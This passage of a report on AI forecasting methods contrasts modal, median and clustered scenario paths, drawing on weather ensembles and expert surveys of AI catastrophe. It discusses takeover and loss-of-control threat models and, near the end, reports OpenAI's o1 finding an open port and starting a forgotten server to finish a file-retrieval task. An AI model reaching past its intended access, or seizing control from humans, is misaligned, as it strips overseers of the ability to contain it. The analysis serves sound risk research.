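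Kahn and Wiener thought a surprise-free projection made in 1900 would have shown a confident world under Western domination, with Britain and France losing ground to Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan. The next 33 years included the First World War, the fall of five major dynasties, the rise of the Soviet Union and the Great Depression. They doubted that anyone speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of what followed.

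Their own projection put the world's population in 2000 at 6.4 billion, fairly close to the real figure of about 6.1 billion. But its list of prosperous economies for 2000 included the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, none of which existed by then. Many different histories could have produced roughly that population, while the survival of those countries depended on the particular history.

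Unlike the *AI 2027* team, Kahn and Wiener dealt with surprises by explicitly excluding them. Their projection left out wars, revolutions, famines and depressions that would transform the older countries, and they suggested that a sceptical reader could use it mainly as a standard for comparison and disagreement. They also described several variations on it, though these stayed fairly close to the original. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) similarly called a later surprise-free projection a tool for exploring trends and not a prediction. They wrote that they wouldn't be surprised if events turned out differently, but would be much less surprised if events went "more or less" as described. "More or less" allows for many nearby paths, so their claim is about a cluster of similar paths.

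Both approaches can be honest. A surprise-free story gives readers a clear starting point but makes the future look too orderly, while a story with invented surprises better conveys how disorderly it will be but gets more of the details wrong. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* leans towards the second approach, recommending that analysts aim for plausibility but warning them not to limit themselves to the most probable situations, since history often produces sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible.

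### When the most probable path is worth knowing

The modal path is informative when it has few branch points, usually because the story covers a short time or leaves most things open. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's specific predictions for August 2025 came true in September, a few weeks late. One of these was a score on OSWorld, a test of how well AI systems use a computer, and the post used results from a newer version of the test. *AI 2027* was only a few months old at the time, and benchmark scores tend to move fairly steadily. A good result over that period is weak evidence about the later parts of the story, which depend on many more branch points.

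It also helps if the most probable path stands out from the others. Kahn and Wiener found that in long-range speculation, often no course of events looks clearly more likely than another. They said that forecasters who want to explore any future in detail then have to make almost arbitrary choices. If a thousand paths are nearly equally probable, a tiny change of opinion can make a different one the most probable.

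Correlations between events can make the modal path much more probable, but links only between successive events don't stop its probability from shrinking as the path gets longer. Suppose that each of the 20 expected events still has an 80% chance overall, but surprises come in runs. After an expected event, the next one has a 90% chance of going as expected, and after a surprise it has only a 40% chance. The modal path then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 11%, compared with 1.2% when the events were independent. Over 100 steps, the probability falls to about one in 42,000. The commenter with the random image similarly argued that links between neighbouring pixels don't solve the problem.

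The modal path's probability rises more when a single cause affects every event. Suppose all 20 events depend on whether AI systems can take over AI research, and the forecaster gives this an 80% chance. Each expected event has a 98% chance if they can and only an 8% chance if they can't. Every event still has an 80% chance overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.08), so a list of separate predictions would look the same as it did with independent events. But the probability of the modal path is now about 0.8 × 0.98²⁰, or 53%.

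The average number of departures is still four, but almost no future has exactly four. If the cause is present, there will usually be none or one, and if it's absent, about 18 of the 20 expected events won't happen. The modal path is therefore either nearly right or almost completely wrong, so arguing about its individual events is mostly a waste of time. The forecaster and critics should instead argue about whether AI systems can take over AI research, and whether the other events depend so heavily on that.

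## When does a median world exist, and what does it describe?

A median requires possibilities that can be put in order. Arrival years have a natural order, but whole futures differ in many ways at once, and there is no obvious reason to place a future with an early war before or after one with a late treaty. A forecaster can therefore give a median arrival year, but needs to choose one quantity to rank futures by before identifying a median future.

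Choosing another quantity can change the median world even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. In the table of six invented paths, ranking by the arrival year of transformative AI put path D, loss of control through political dependence, in the middle. Suppose the same forecaster also estimates how much of the world economy AI systems run in 2040. The figures are 10% if states slow development (F), 40% if safety work succeeds (E), 50% after military delegation (C), 60% after political dependence (D), 90% after economic competition (B) and 95% after a sudden seizure of power (A). Adding up the paths' probabilities in this order gives 18% after F, 38% after E and 51% after C, so the median world is now C.

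Some questions have no median. If five companies might build the first superhuman AI system, one may be the most likely to do it, but none is the median company.

A yes-or-no outcome has a median, but it contains very little information. If catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, the median is 1 when the probability of catastrophe is above 50% and 0 when it is below 50%. Catastrophe is the median outcome for the forecaster with the six paths, who gives it 62%, but it would also be the median outcome for someone who gave it 51% or 99%.

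Two forecasts from November 2026 fall on opposite sides of 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Eight days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". The median answer to "Will it arrive in 2027?" is therefore yes for Lifland and colleagues and no for Mowshowitz, though their probabilities may be quite close.

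Even a date can lack a median. Someone who gives a 55% chance that transformative AI never arrives has no median arrival year, because the probabilities of all the years add up to only 45%. Forecasters can exclude some futures, as Lifland and colleagues did by assuming no substantial slowdown, but this changes the median. In the six-path table, the same assumption removes path F and leaves 82 percentage points of probability. The halfway point is 41, which falls in path C, so the median year moves from 2035 to 2034 and the median world changes from political dependence to military delegation.

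### Why the most likely year comes before the median year

On a symmetrical bell curve, the most likely date (the mode) is also the median, because half the probability lies on each side of the peak. Forecasts of AI milestones are usually right-skewed, which means the probability rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, because the milestone can't arrive before today but could be decades away. More than half the probability then lies after the peak, so the median is later than the mode.

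In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay about planning under uncertainty, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord found the same general shape in 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, even though their medians were very different.

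The median depends on how much probability falls in late years, but not on how late those years are. If Kokotajlo moved all the probability he had placed after 2050 to the year 2500, his median would still be 2030, while his mean would move by decades.

Ord thought that neither the mode nor the median summed up this distribution well. The peak was its only real feature, but Kokotajlo thought the milestone probably wouldn't arrive by that date. The median was at an unremarkable point on the curve, and Ord expected almost everyone to hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years". He imagined a smart policymaker understanding the whole distribution and concluding that the milestone could come next year or six presidential terms from now.

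He also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, got 28%, the next term 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms 24%. The most likely year, 2028, is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. The mode therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts in years or terms, but the median doesn't, since 2030 falls in the next term.

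According to Forethought, much of the disagreement about AI dates may come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Some emphasise that AI could transform the world within a few years, while others say it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than a few. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. Ord was forecasting when AI would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and would already be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo was forecasting a different milestone, so the gap between their medians isn't purely a disagreement.

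The median year also leaves most of the story open. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the same US president and much the same leading companies and technologies as today. By 2035, he thinks, other companies might lead, unemployment might have reached double digits and China might have invaded Taiwan. The date alone doesn't determine these details, so a forecaster whose median is 2030 has a cluster of different futures with that arrival year. A story about "the median world" picks one path from the cluster, and only its arrival date is a median.

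### How Kokotajlo's forecast changed during 2026

Kokotajlo's forecast has changed since Ord wrote about it. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It is an easier milestone than matching top experts at nearly everything, so its median isn't directly comparable to the 2030 figure.

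In the summer, a reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo had moved his modal year for top-expert AI from 2027 to 2028 and lowered his probability of its arrival by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. If the reader had the figures right, a small change in probability accompanied a full-year shift in the mode, which can happen when two years are nearly tied.

The November update made a much larger change. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

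The group now gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert AI would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial slowdown. The median is therefore before 2028 for anyone at the top of this range and in 2028 or later for anyone at the bottom. Reporting only those medians would hide that everyone in the group thought arrival before 2028 and arrival later were both quite likely. Mowshowitz thought the updates went in the right direction but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as a "baseline scenario rather than a possibility".

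### Three dates from one forecast

The AI Futures Project reports some of its forecasts as three dates: the modal year, the median arrival date, and an "arrival date with median parameters", which comes from its computer model. The model's parameters are uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI is speeding up programming, and each forecaster gives a distribution for each one.

To calculate the median arrival date, the project uses Monte Carlo simulation. It runs the model many times with parameter values drawn from these distributions and finds the date by which the milestone has arrived in half the runs. The date with median parameters comes from one run, with every parameter set to its own median. The project warns that the two dates can sometimes differ significantly.

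An invented model shows why. Suppose AI can automate research only when both the hardware and the software are ready. Each is equally likely to be ready in any year from 2026 to 2034, independently of the other, so each has a median of 2030. If both are set to their medians, the model has AI automating research in 2030. But each has only a five-in-nine chance of being ready by the end of 2030, so the chance that both are ready by then is 5/9 × 5/9, or 31%. That chance doesn't pass 50% until 2032, which is the true median.

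The median arrival date can also be earlier than the date the model gives with median parameters. If either the hardware or the software were enough by itself, the median would be 2028, but the model with median parameters would still give 2030. The two dates can differ when a model combines several uncertain parameters. With only one, they would agree as long as raising it always moved the arrival date in the same direction.

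One of the simple models in the November update puts the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in either July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation accounts for uncertainty about the parameters. The gap is small here, but it comes entirely from the choice of statistic.

This third date also contributed to the newspapers' confusion of modes with medians. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared its old modal year with the new model's date for median parameters. The project's website showed Lifland's parameters by default, and the newspapers mistook them for Kokotajlo's, so they were also unknowingly comparing different people's forecasts.

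The modal year in *AI 2027* was 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-writers later added a note that their medians had been "somewhat longer", with a link to an introduction to right-skewed distributions. The project's records put Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI at 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, while Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Comparing the scenario's modal year with Lifland's new median would suggest a delay of about eight years, but neither man had moved his own median by more than about four.

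A median can also come from a model or a person. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's. His median for top-expert AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model made the later stages too slow. The model left out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

### How likely steps add up to an unlikely schedule

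The difference between modes and medians grows when a forecast has several steps in a row. Suppose AI developers have to solve five problems one after another, and the time for each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for delays because it is never negative and has a long right tail. The median time for each problem is six months, and sigma (σ), which measures the spread of the logarithm, is 0.8. Each problem then has roughly a two-thirds chance of taking between 2.7 and 13.4 months.

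For a lognormal distribution with median m, the other two averages are:

mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

One problem therefore has a mode of about 3.2 months and a mean of about 8.3. If the five times are independent, the results in months are:

| Statistic | One problem | Five problems, added up | The total time itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.2 | 16 | about 32 |
| Median | 6 | 30 | about 38 |
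| Mean | 8.3 | 41 | 41 |

Only the means can be added to get the corresponding value for the total. The total's median and mode have no simple formula, so the last column approximates the total with a lognormal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The variance is about 61 for one problem and 306 for all five. The total's σ² is then ln(1 + 306/41.3²), or about 0.165, and the two formulas above give a median of about 38 months and a mode of about 32 months.

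If a forecaster writes a story using the most likely duration for each problem, all the problems are solved after 16 months. The chance of finishing that soon is only around 1%. Using the median durations gives 30 months, but the chance that this is long enough is still less than 30%, because a problem can take at most six months less than its median and can take years more.

In 2025, a reader of *AI 2027* pointed out that adding up conditional modes, the most likely time for each step given the steps before it, doesn't give the mode of the total. The commenter said the sum will generally be too early when delays are right-skewed, except perhaps when the steps are correlated in particular ways. Lifland replied that he had used "mode" only for the most likely arrival year of a superhuman coder, not for a sum of steps.

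Another commenter tried to explain why the scenario was set earlier than its writers' medians by comparing it to a project plan. Someone's best estimate for a project might be six months, even though the steps they write down add up to four. The other two months are for delays, including some they can't name in advance. The four-month version would be a poor guide to when the work will be finished, but the commenter thought it could still be more useful to a colleague who wanted to follow the reasoning or improve the plan.

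The amount of time the step-by-step version leaves out depends on whether the delays are independent. If a single cause, such as the supply of computer chips, made all five problems equally fast or slow, the total would be five times the length of one problem, with a mode of 16 months, a median of 30 and a mean of 41. Adding up the five modes or medians would then give exactly the mode or median of the total. Real delays probably fall between full independence and a single shared cause, since some causes affect every step and others affect only one.

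Forecasters sometimes add medians as a shortcut. In April 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland took his 2030 median for a superhuman coder and added a year to get his median for AGI. The error is likely to be small here because he added one short step to a much more uncertain date. The shortcut would be riskier with many steps.

### When the median features don't fit together

A forecaster who builds a median world by taking the median of each feature separately, instead of ranking futures by one quantity, can end up with an impossible world.

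Suppose a forecaster is certain that exactly one of three events will happen and set off a catastrophe: a cyberattack, a war or an engineered pandemic. Each has a one-third chance of happening, so the median outcome for each is that it doesn't happen. Combining these medians gives a world with no cyberattack, war or pandemic. The forecaster gives that world a probability of zero, because it contains nothing to set off the catastrophe they are certain will happen.

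The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose one of three companies will end up with 80% of the computing power used for AI and the other two with 10% each, and all three are equally likely to be the leader. Each company's median share is 10%, so a world that combines these medians accounts for only 30% of the computing power. The means do add up to 100%, but they describe three equal companies, which the forecaster has also ruled out. In the example of five independent delays, a world made of medians would have five six-month steps, which add up to 30 months, but a total of 38 months.

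These mistakes would be caught by Nate Soares's test from the MIRI discussion, which requires the forecaster to produce one example with all the claimed features. A forecaster who wants a central story therefore needs to choose a complete one.

Statisticians have methods for finding the median of a collection of curves, such as temperatures over a year. One is band depth, which Sara López-Pintado and Juan Romo proposed in *On the Concept of Depth for Functional Data* (2009). In its simplest form, the method takes every pair of curves and checks which curves stay inside the band between them from beginning to end. A curve's depth is the share of bands that contain it, and the deepest curve is the median. Curves that cross each other often may stay inside few bands, so López-Pintado and Romo also defined a version that measures how much of the time a curve spends inside each band.

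A forecaster could use this method on simulated histories of, for example, the percentage of AI research that AI systems do each year. The deepest history would be one the model had produced, so it couldn't combine values that the model never produces together. But the method needs a quantity that can be higher or lower at each date. A forecaster can't use it to choose between the cyberattack, the war and the pandemic, because none of them is between the other two. The deepest history also needn't be especially probable. If the model produced 100 equally likely histories, the deepest would have a probability of only 1%.

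## Which paths are similar enough to count as one mainline?

A detailed path usually has a very small probability, even if it is the most likely path or the median one. To get a mainline with a sizeable probability, a forecaster has to group similar paths and add up their probabilities. Grouping them requires deciding which differences to ignore, and that decision can change the mainline as much as any belief about AI.

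The forecaster chooses some features, such as whether humans lose control suddenly or gradually, and uses them to sort the possible paths into non-overlapping categories. They then add up the probabilities of the paths in each category and take the most probable category as the mainline. Because a category is hard to picture, they usually also describe one path from it as a story.

In the table of six invented paths, the most probable category was gradual loss of control, at 40%. Path B, in which economic competition pushes people out, is in that category but has a probability of only 14%. If the forecaster uses path B to illustrate the category, a reader who hears that story together with the 40% figure will think it nearly three times as likely as the forecaster does.

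The most probable path in a category also isn't always the best to represent it. Path C, military delegation, has a probability of 13%, slightly less than B's. But its date, 2034, falls between those of the other two paths, so it is the better choice for a story with typical timing.

### How splitting a path changes the mainline

Suppose the forecaster realises that path A, a sudden seizure of power, could begin with either a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, and splits it into two paths with a probability of 11% each. The modal path is now E, in which safety work succeeds, at 20%. The split has changed the mainline from a seizure of power to a good outcome, although the forecaster still gives catastrophe a probability of 62%. Their median year is also still 2035, because both new paths have the same date as A.

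Splitting E into two equal halves would make F, in which states slow AI development, the modal path at 18%. Splitting F as well would make B the modal path at 14%.

Splitting A but not E breaks the rule that paths should be similarly detailed. That rule is hard to apply, though, because there is no common unit for measuring detail. "Safety work succeeds" could cover dozens of technical methods, and "AI systems suddenly seize power" could cover dozens of plots.

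Grouping the original rows differently also changes the answer:

| How the forecaster divides the futures | Heaviest category | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| By whether a catastrophe happens | Catastrophe (A, B, C, D) | 62% |
| By whether transformative AI arrives before 2035 | It arrives later (D, E, F) | 51% |
| By what decides the outcome: governments and armies, markets, AI systems acting alone, or safety research | Governments and armies (C, D, F) | 44% |
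| By the kind of story | Gradual loss of control (B, C, D) | 40% |
| Into the six original rows | Sudden seizure of power (A) | 22% |
| Into seven rows, with A split in two | Safety work succeeds (E) | 20% |

All six answers come from the same beliefs. Wider categories tend to have higher probabilities, and a single category containing every future would have a probability of 100%, so a higher probability doesn't make one mainline better than another. The 51% category contains a catastrophe, a success and a slowdown, which have little in common except a late date.

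The same thing happens in Eli Lifland's example of a finely divided list of AI goals, where "very well aligned" is the most likely entry. A forecaster might give 25% to a well-aligned system and 15% to each of five different misaligned goals. Good alignment would then be the most likely single outcome, but the total chance of misalignment would be 75%.

The result depends on treating "well aligned" as one category. A well-aligned system could be loyal to its company's leaders, to a government or to a published set of rules. If the forecaster split the 25% roughly equally among these, each would get about 8%, less than any of the misaligned goals.

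Lifland told AXRP that the team didn't know what goals the AI would have, so they listed hypotheses, which they published as a separate forecast with the scenario, and put the one they thought most likely into the story. They also tried to write what they thought most likely on broader questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. They therefore considered misalignment likely, but the particular goal in the story was only one example of it, with a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

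### How weather services group their forecasts

Every day, weather forecasters use a standard procedure to summarise many possible futures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, with slightly different starting conditions. According to ECMWF's *ENS cluster products*, the centre groups these forecasts into clusters by comparing the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. A map of these heights shows the large-scale flow of air. Two forecasts belong to the same cluster only if their maps develop similarly over several days.

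Ferranti and Corti (2011) explain the calculation in *New clustering products*. A computer picks a few forecasts at random as starting points and assigns every other forecast to the nearest one. It finds the average of each group, reassigns the forecasts to the nearest average, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. It runs this process many times from different starting points and keeps the grouping whose clusters are furthest apart relative to the differences within them. It then compares the result with results from artificial data that has no real groups, because the method always produces some grouping.

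On 2 February 2011, the 51 forecasts for five to seven days ahead fell into clusters of 22, 15 and 14. Since the forecasts are designed to be equally likely, the clusters had probabilities of about 43%, 29% and 27%. The centre illustrated each cluster with the forecast closest to its middle, which on its own had a probability of only about 2%.

All three representatives began the period with the same large-scale wind pattern. By the seventh day, the pattern had changed in two of them but not in the representative of the largest cluster. A forecaster who reported only the largest cluster would have predicted no change. But the other two clusters together contained 29 of the 51 forecasts, and Ferranti and Corti noted that a change was more likely than not.

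They also measured how much accuracy clustering loses by comparing the full ensemble, for most of 2010, with a simplified version in which each representative stood for its whole cluster. The simplified version was less accurate than the full ensemble but more accurate than the same number of forecasts chosen at random. *Clustering*, a page in ECMWF's user guide, similarly describes the method as a compromise between condensing information and losing some that may be important.

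Sometimes the forecasts are spread too evenly for the procedure to find significant clusters, and the centre reports none. An AI forecaster whose scenarios are just as scattered could likewise decline to name a mainline. Describing the whole distribution, as Paul Christiano tends to do, would suit that case well.

Weather forecasters can also check whether a cluster's size is a good guide to its probability. Gainford, Frame and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Value of Clustering Convection-Permitting Ensemble Forecasts*, grouped rainfall forecasts from the UK Met Office's 18-member ensembles for the summer of 2023. They then used radar to find which cluster's representative forecast was closest to the rain that fell. If size is a good guide, the representative of a cluster containing 12 of the 18 forecasts should be closest about two-thirds of the time. The results followed this rule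 fairly well, especially for forecasts further ahead.

This test shows only which representative was the least wrong, so even the best one could be a poor forecast. The representative of the largest cluster was usually slightly less accurate than the single forecast closest to the middle of the whole ensemble. At least for summer rain in Britain, someone who has to rely on one forecast might therefore do better with the central one than with one from the largest cluster.

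AI forecasters can group similar scenarios as weather forecasters do, but they can't check the groups against past observations. ECMWF compares its forecasts with four large-scale weather patterns that it identified from 29 years of data, and Gainford and colleagues had a summer of radar readings. Nobody has a record of past transitions to superhuman AI to show which differences between them matter. AI forecasters also can't estimate how probable a group is by counting the published stories in it. Meteorologists design the forecasts in an ensemble to be roughly equally likely, but published AI stories aren't chosen that way. If writers produce ten stories about sudden takeovers for every story about gradual decline, that ratio reflects what they like to write more than which outcome is more probable.

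### How experts divide catastrophe into types

There are no past cases, so the best available evidence comes from asking people. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate how probable each of several scenarios was, given that assumption. Their definition of existential catastrophe went beyond human extinction or a permanent loss of control to include futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

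They offered five scenarios and an "other" option. In one, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these eventually push humans aside. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The remaining two are a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI.

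The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but individual respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. They also weren't confident in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The category with the highest median probability was "other", at 20%. If that is the mainline, it isn't any particular path, and most of the alternatives that respondents described in their comments had never been written up publicly. But the three scenarios about misaligned AI systems rank above "other" when combined. The median respondent gave them a total of 50%, even though none of them had a median above 12.5%.

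(Since medians don't add up, this total can be higher than the sum of the three medians, which is at most 37.5%.)

Clarke and colleagues warned that the survey had several limitations, particularly the difficulty of keeping its scenarios from overlapping. A reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include catastrophes caused by too little AI, such as a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI system could have prevented if anyone had built one. Another reader objected that too much and too little AI call for very different actions. One of the survey's authors replied that combining them was reasonable because humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI, but agreed that the instructions should have been clearer.

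The survey predates ChatGPT, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later research has only partly replaced it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows why an overall probability of doom can't tell us this. In its model, a probability of nearly 20% could come from someone who gives 50% to each of four underlying questions, or from someone who thinks transformative AI is inevitable and probably uncontrollable but will most likely be well aligned. According to the paper, there were no known expert estimates for the four questions.

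The largest recent comparison of AI risks comes from a study that ran in late 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds, so that participants could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They set a much lower bar for catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. If organisations and governments took no extra precautions against AI risks, the mean probabilities of catastrophe included:

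| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

These figures can't be shares of a single total, because the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%, which adds up to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong to both of the first two categories. If the system's developer had released it early to beat a rival, competition would be a factor as well.

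The 24 categories come from an earlier project that sorted more than 1,700 documented risks, putting each into the single most relevant category. That works for classifying descriptions of risks, but a single future can contain several of the risks at once. A government can therefore learn from the study which risks worry experts most, but not which kind of catastrophe is most likely. The experts also had no clear common answer about what worried them most. When each could choose three risks, only 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

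### Choosing a partition

A forecast's partition should cover every possible future, but people who write scenarios for planning often have good reasons to leave some out. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They are a plateau in AI progress, dominance by a few large companies, international diplomacy, an arms race, and a rapid takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is, and they have more than one possible ending.

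The Centre for Future Generations arrived at them by listing 25 factors that could matter for important decisions and reducing these to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 (2⁹) ways. The researchers removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity into about ten main stories, which they later revised with the help of outside experts.

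The researchers decided against giving the scenarios probabilities because they wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. The scenarios would also need changes before their probabilities could add up to 100%. For example, the researchers left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more for policy. A forecaster using these scenarios would need to add at least an "everything else" category, which might get the highest probability, as it did in the 2021 survey.

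The plateau scenario also shows that similar paths can end very differently. Its two endings share a history until mid-2027, when a leading company finishes an enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors lose interest and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. If it succeeds, powerful models spread and criminals use them for a wave of cyberattacks. Grouping the endings together makes sense for someone studying the next two years, but not for someone who runs a hospital's computer network, because the attacks happen in only one of them.

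Avoiding overlap usually requires a rule for mixed cases. In the six-path table, a gradual loss of control belongs to the domain in which people first lose control permanently. Clarke and colleagues used similar rules for some of their scenarios, such as excluding misuse in war from the misuse category. Such a rule can be somewhat arbitrary and still prevent overlap, as long as everyone who gives a probability knows it.

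The forecaster should also decide how to divide paths into groups before adding up the probabilities. Otherwise they can try several groupings and keep the one that makes their favourite story the mainline. They could also stretch a category to fit what happened, for example by counting a fairly sudden coup as "gradual loss of control". The Centre for Future Generations changed its categories partway through a planning exercise, giving its arms race scenario two endings after experts suggested that rivalry might lead to a long standoff instead of open conflict. That was sensible for planning, but a forecaster who makes such a change should publish the old and new groupings together.

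These rules still allow many partitions, and one way to choose between them is by what the forecast is for. There is little reason to separate paths that call for the same preparations, but combining paths that call for different ones hides something the user needs to know. Ferranti and Corti similarly suggest that people who mainly care about surface weather should make their own clusters from surface data, because the standard clusters are based on air flow several kilometres up.

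The best partition can therefore differ between people who share the same beliefs. A health ministry has good reason to split path A into a version that starts with a pandemic and one that starts with a cyberattack, because it would prepare for them differently. An AI company deciding whether its new system is safe enough to release might not need to split it, since it would want to withhold a system likely to cause either. If the rest of the table stays the same, the ministry's most probable path is a good ending, while the company's is a sudden seizure of power.

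## Can catastrophe be likely when every story of it is unlikely?

Catastrophe can be likely even when every story of it is unlikely, because an outcome's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. Detailed stories of survival are improbable too. A thousand paths to catastrophe at 0.06% each add up to 60%, so someone can be right to find each of those stories far-fetched and still be in great danger. But a thousand paths at 0.001% each add up to only 1%, so a long list of stories doesn't make catastrophe likely either.

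The probability of catastrophe depends on the combined probability of the paths that lead to it, not on how many there are. In the 20-step example, suppose catastrophe follows whenever four or fewer of the expected events fail to happen. Only 6,196 of the roughly one million paths then end in catastrophe, and none has a probability above 1.2%, but their combined probability is 63%. If catastrophe instead follows only when seven or more expected events fail to happen, 94% of the paths end in catastrophe, but their combined probability is only 9%.

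A forecaster who thinks catastrophe is likely therefore needs a reason why the paths with most of the probability end the same way, which this report calls convergence. The forecaster can measure it by grouping the paths into routes, such as "through cyberattacks" or "through economic competition", multiplying the chance that events take each route by the chance that the route ends in catastrophe, and adding the results. If the routes that together have 90% of the probability each have at least an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is at least 72%, however the 90% is divided among them.

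### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess to argue for convergence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, because that would require playing at least as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of AI systems in the real world. The smarter a system is, the harder its actions are to predict, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

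The prediction works because Stockfish selects moves for their results. If an opponent blocks one attack, the program switches to another, so most of the blocked path's probability shifts to other winning paths. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a small real example from the book. OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server and completed the task.

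In both examples, people supplied the goal. The chess argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that if a far more capable AI system steers towards a future in which humans have no control, it will probably get there. Critics also ask why the future should resemble a two-sided game that one side has to lose. The starting position matters too, since an ordinary player can beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts without its queen.

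The book's introduction gives two other comparisons, which the blogger Lincoln Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* A person who buys one lottery ticket almost certainly won't win, although nobody knows which numbers will be drawn. We also know that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to calculate where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky and Soares write of the ice that "we know where almost all paths lead". They call such predictions easy calls, and they consider human extinction by superhuman AI to be one, though they think predicting the method it would use is a hard call.

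The lottery most closely matches their argument about what AI systems will want. According to AI Frontiers, they think that only a vanishingly narrow set of the drives that training could produce would be compatible with human flourishing. But developers choose the training data and reward the behaviour they like, so an AI's goals aren't drawn at random, and safe goals could be likely even if they are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

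Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, by analogy with evolution, that this steering will fail. Evolution selected people who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that evolution could change only the genome, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the network, much as learning changes a brain, and that a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will predictably think so too. This dispute matters more to the probability of catastrophe than any detail of how AI systems might win a conflict, because the outcome of nearly every path depends on whether the steering works.

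Quirk's own view shows that a reader can accept one half of the argument and doubt the other. He agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less persuaded that it would decide to, and he thinks the comparison with physics implies too much certainty. (He still wants people not to build it.)

### Soares's list of things that must go right

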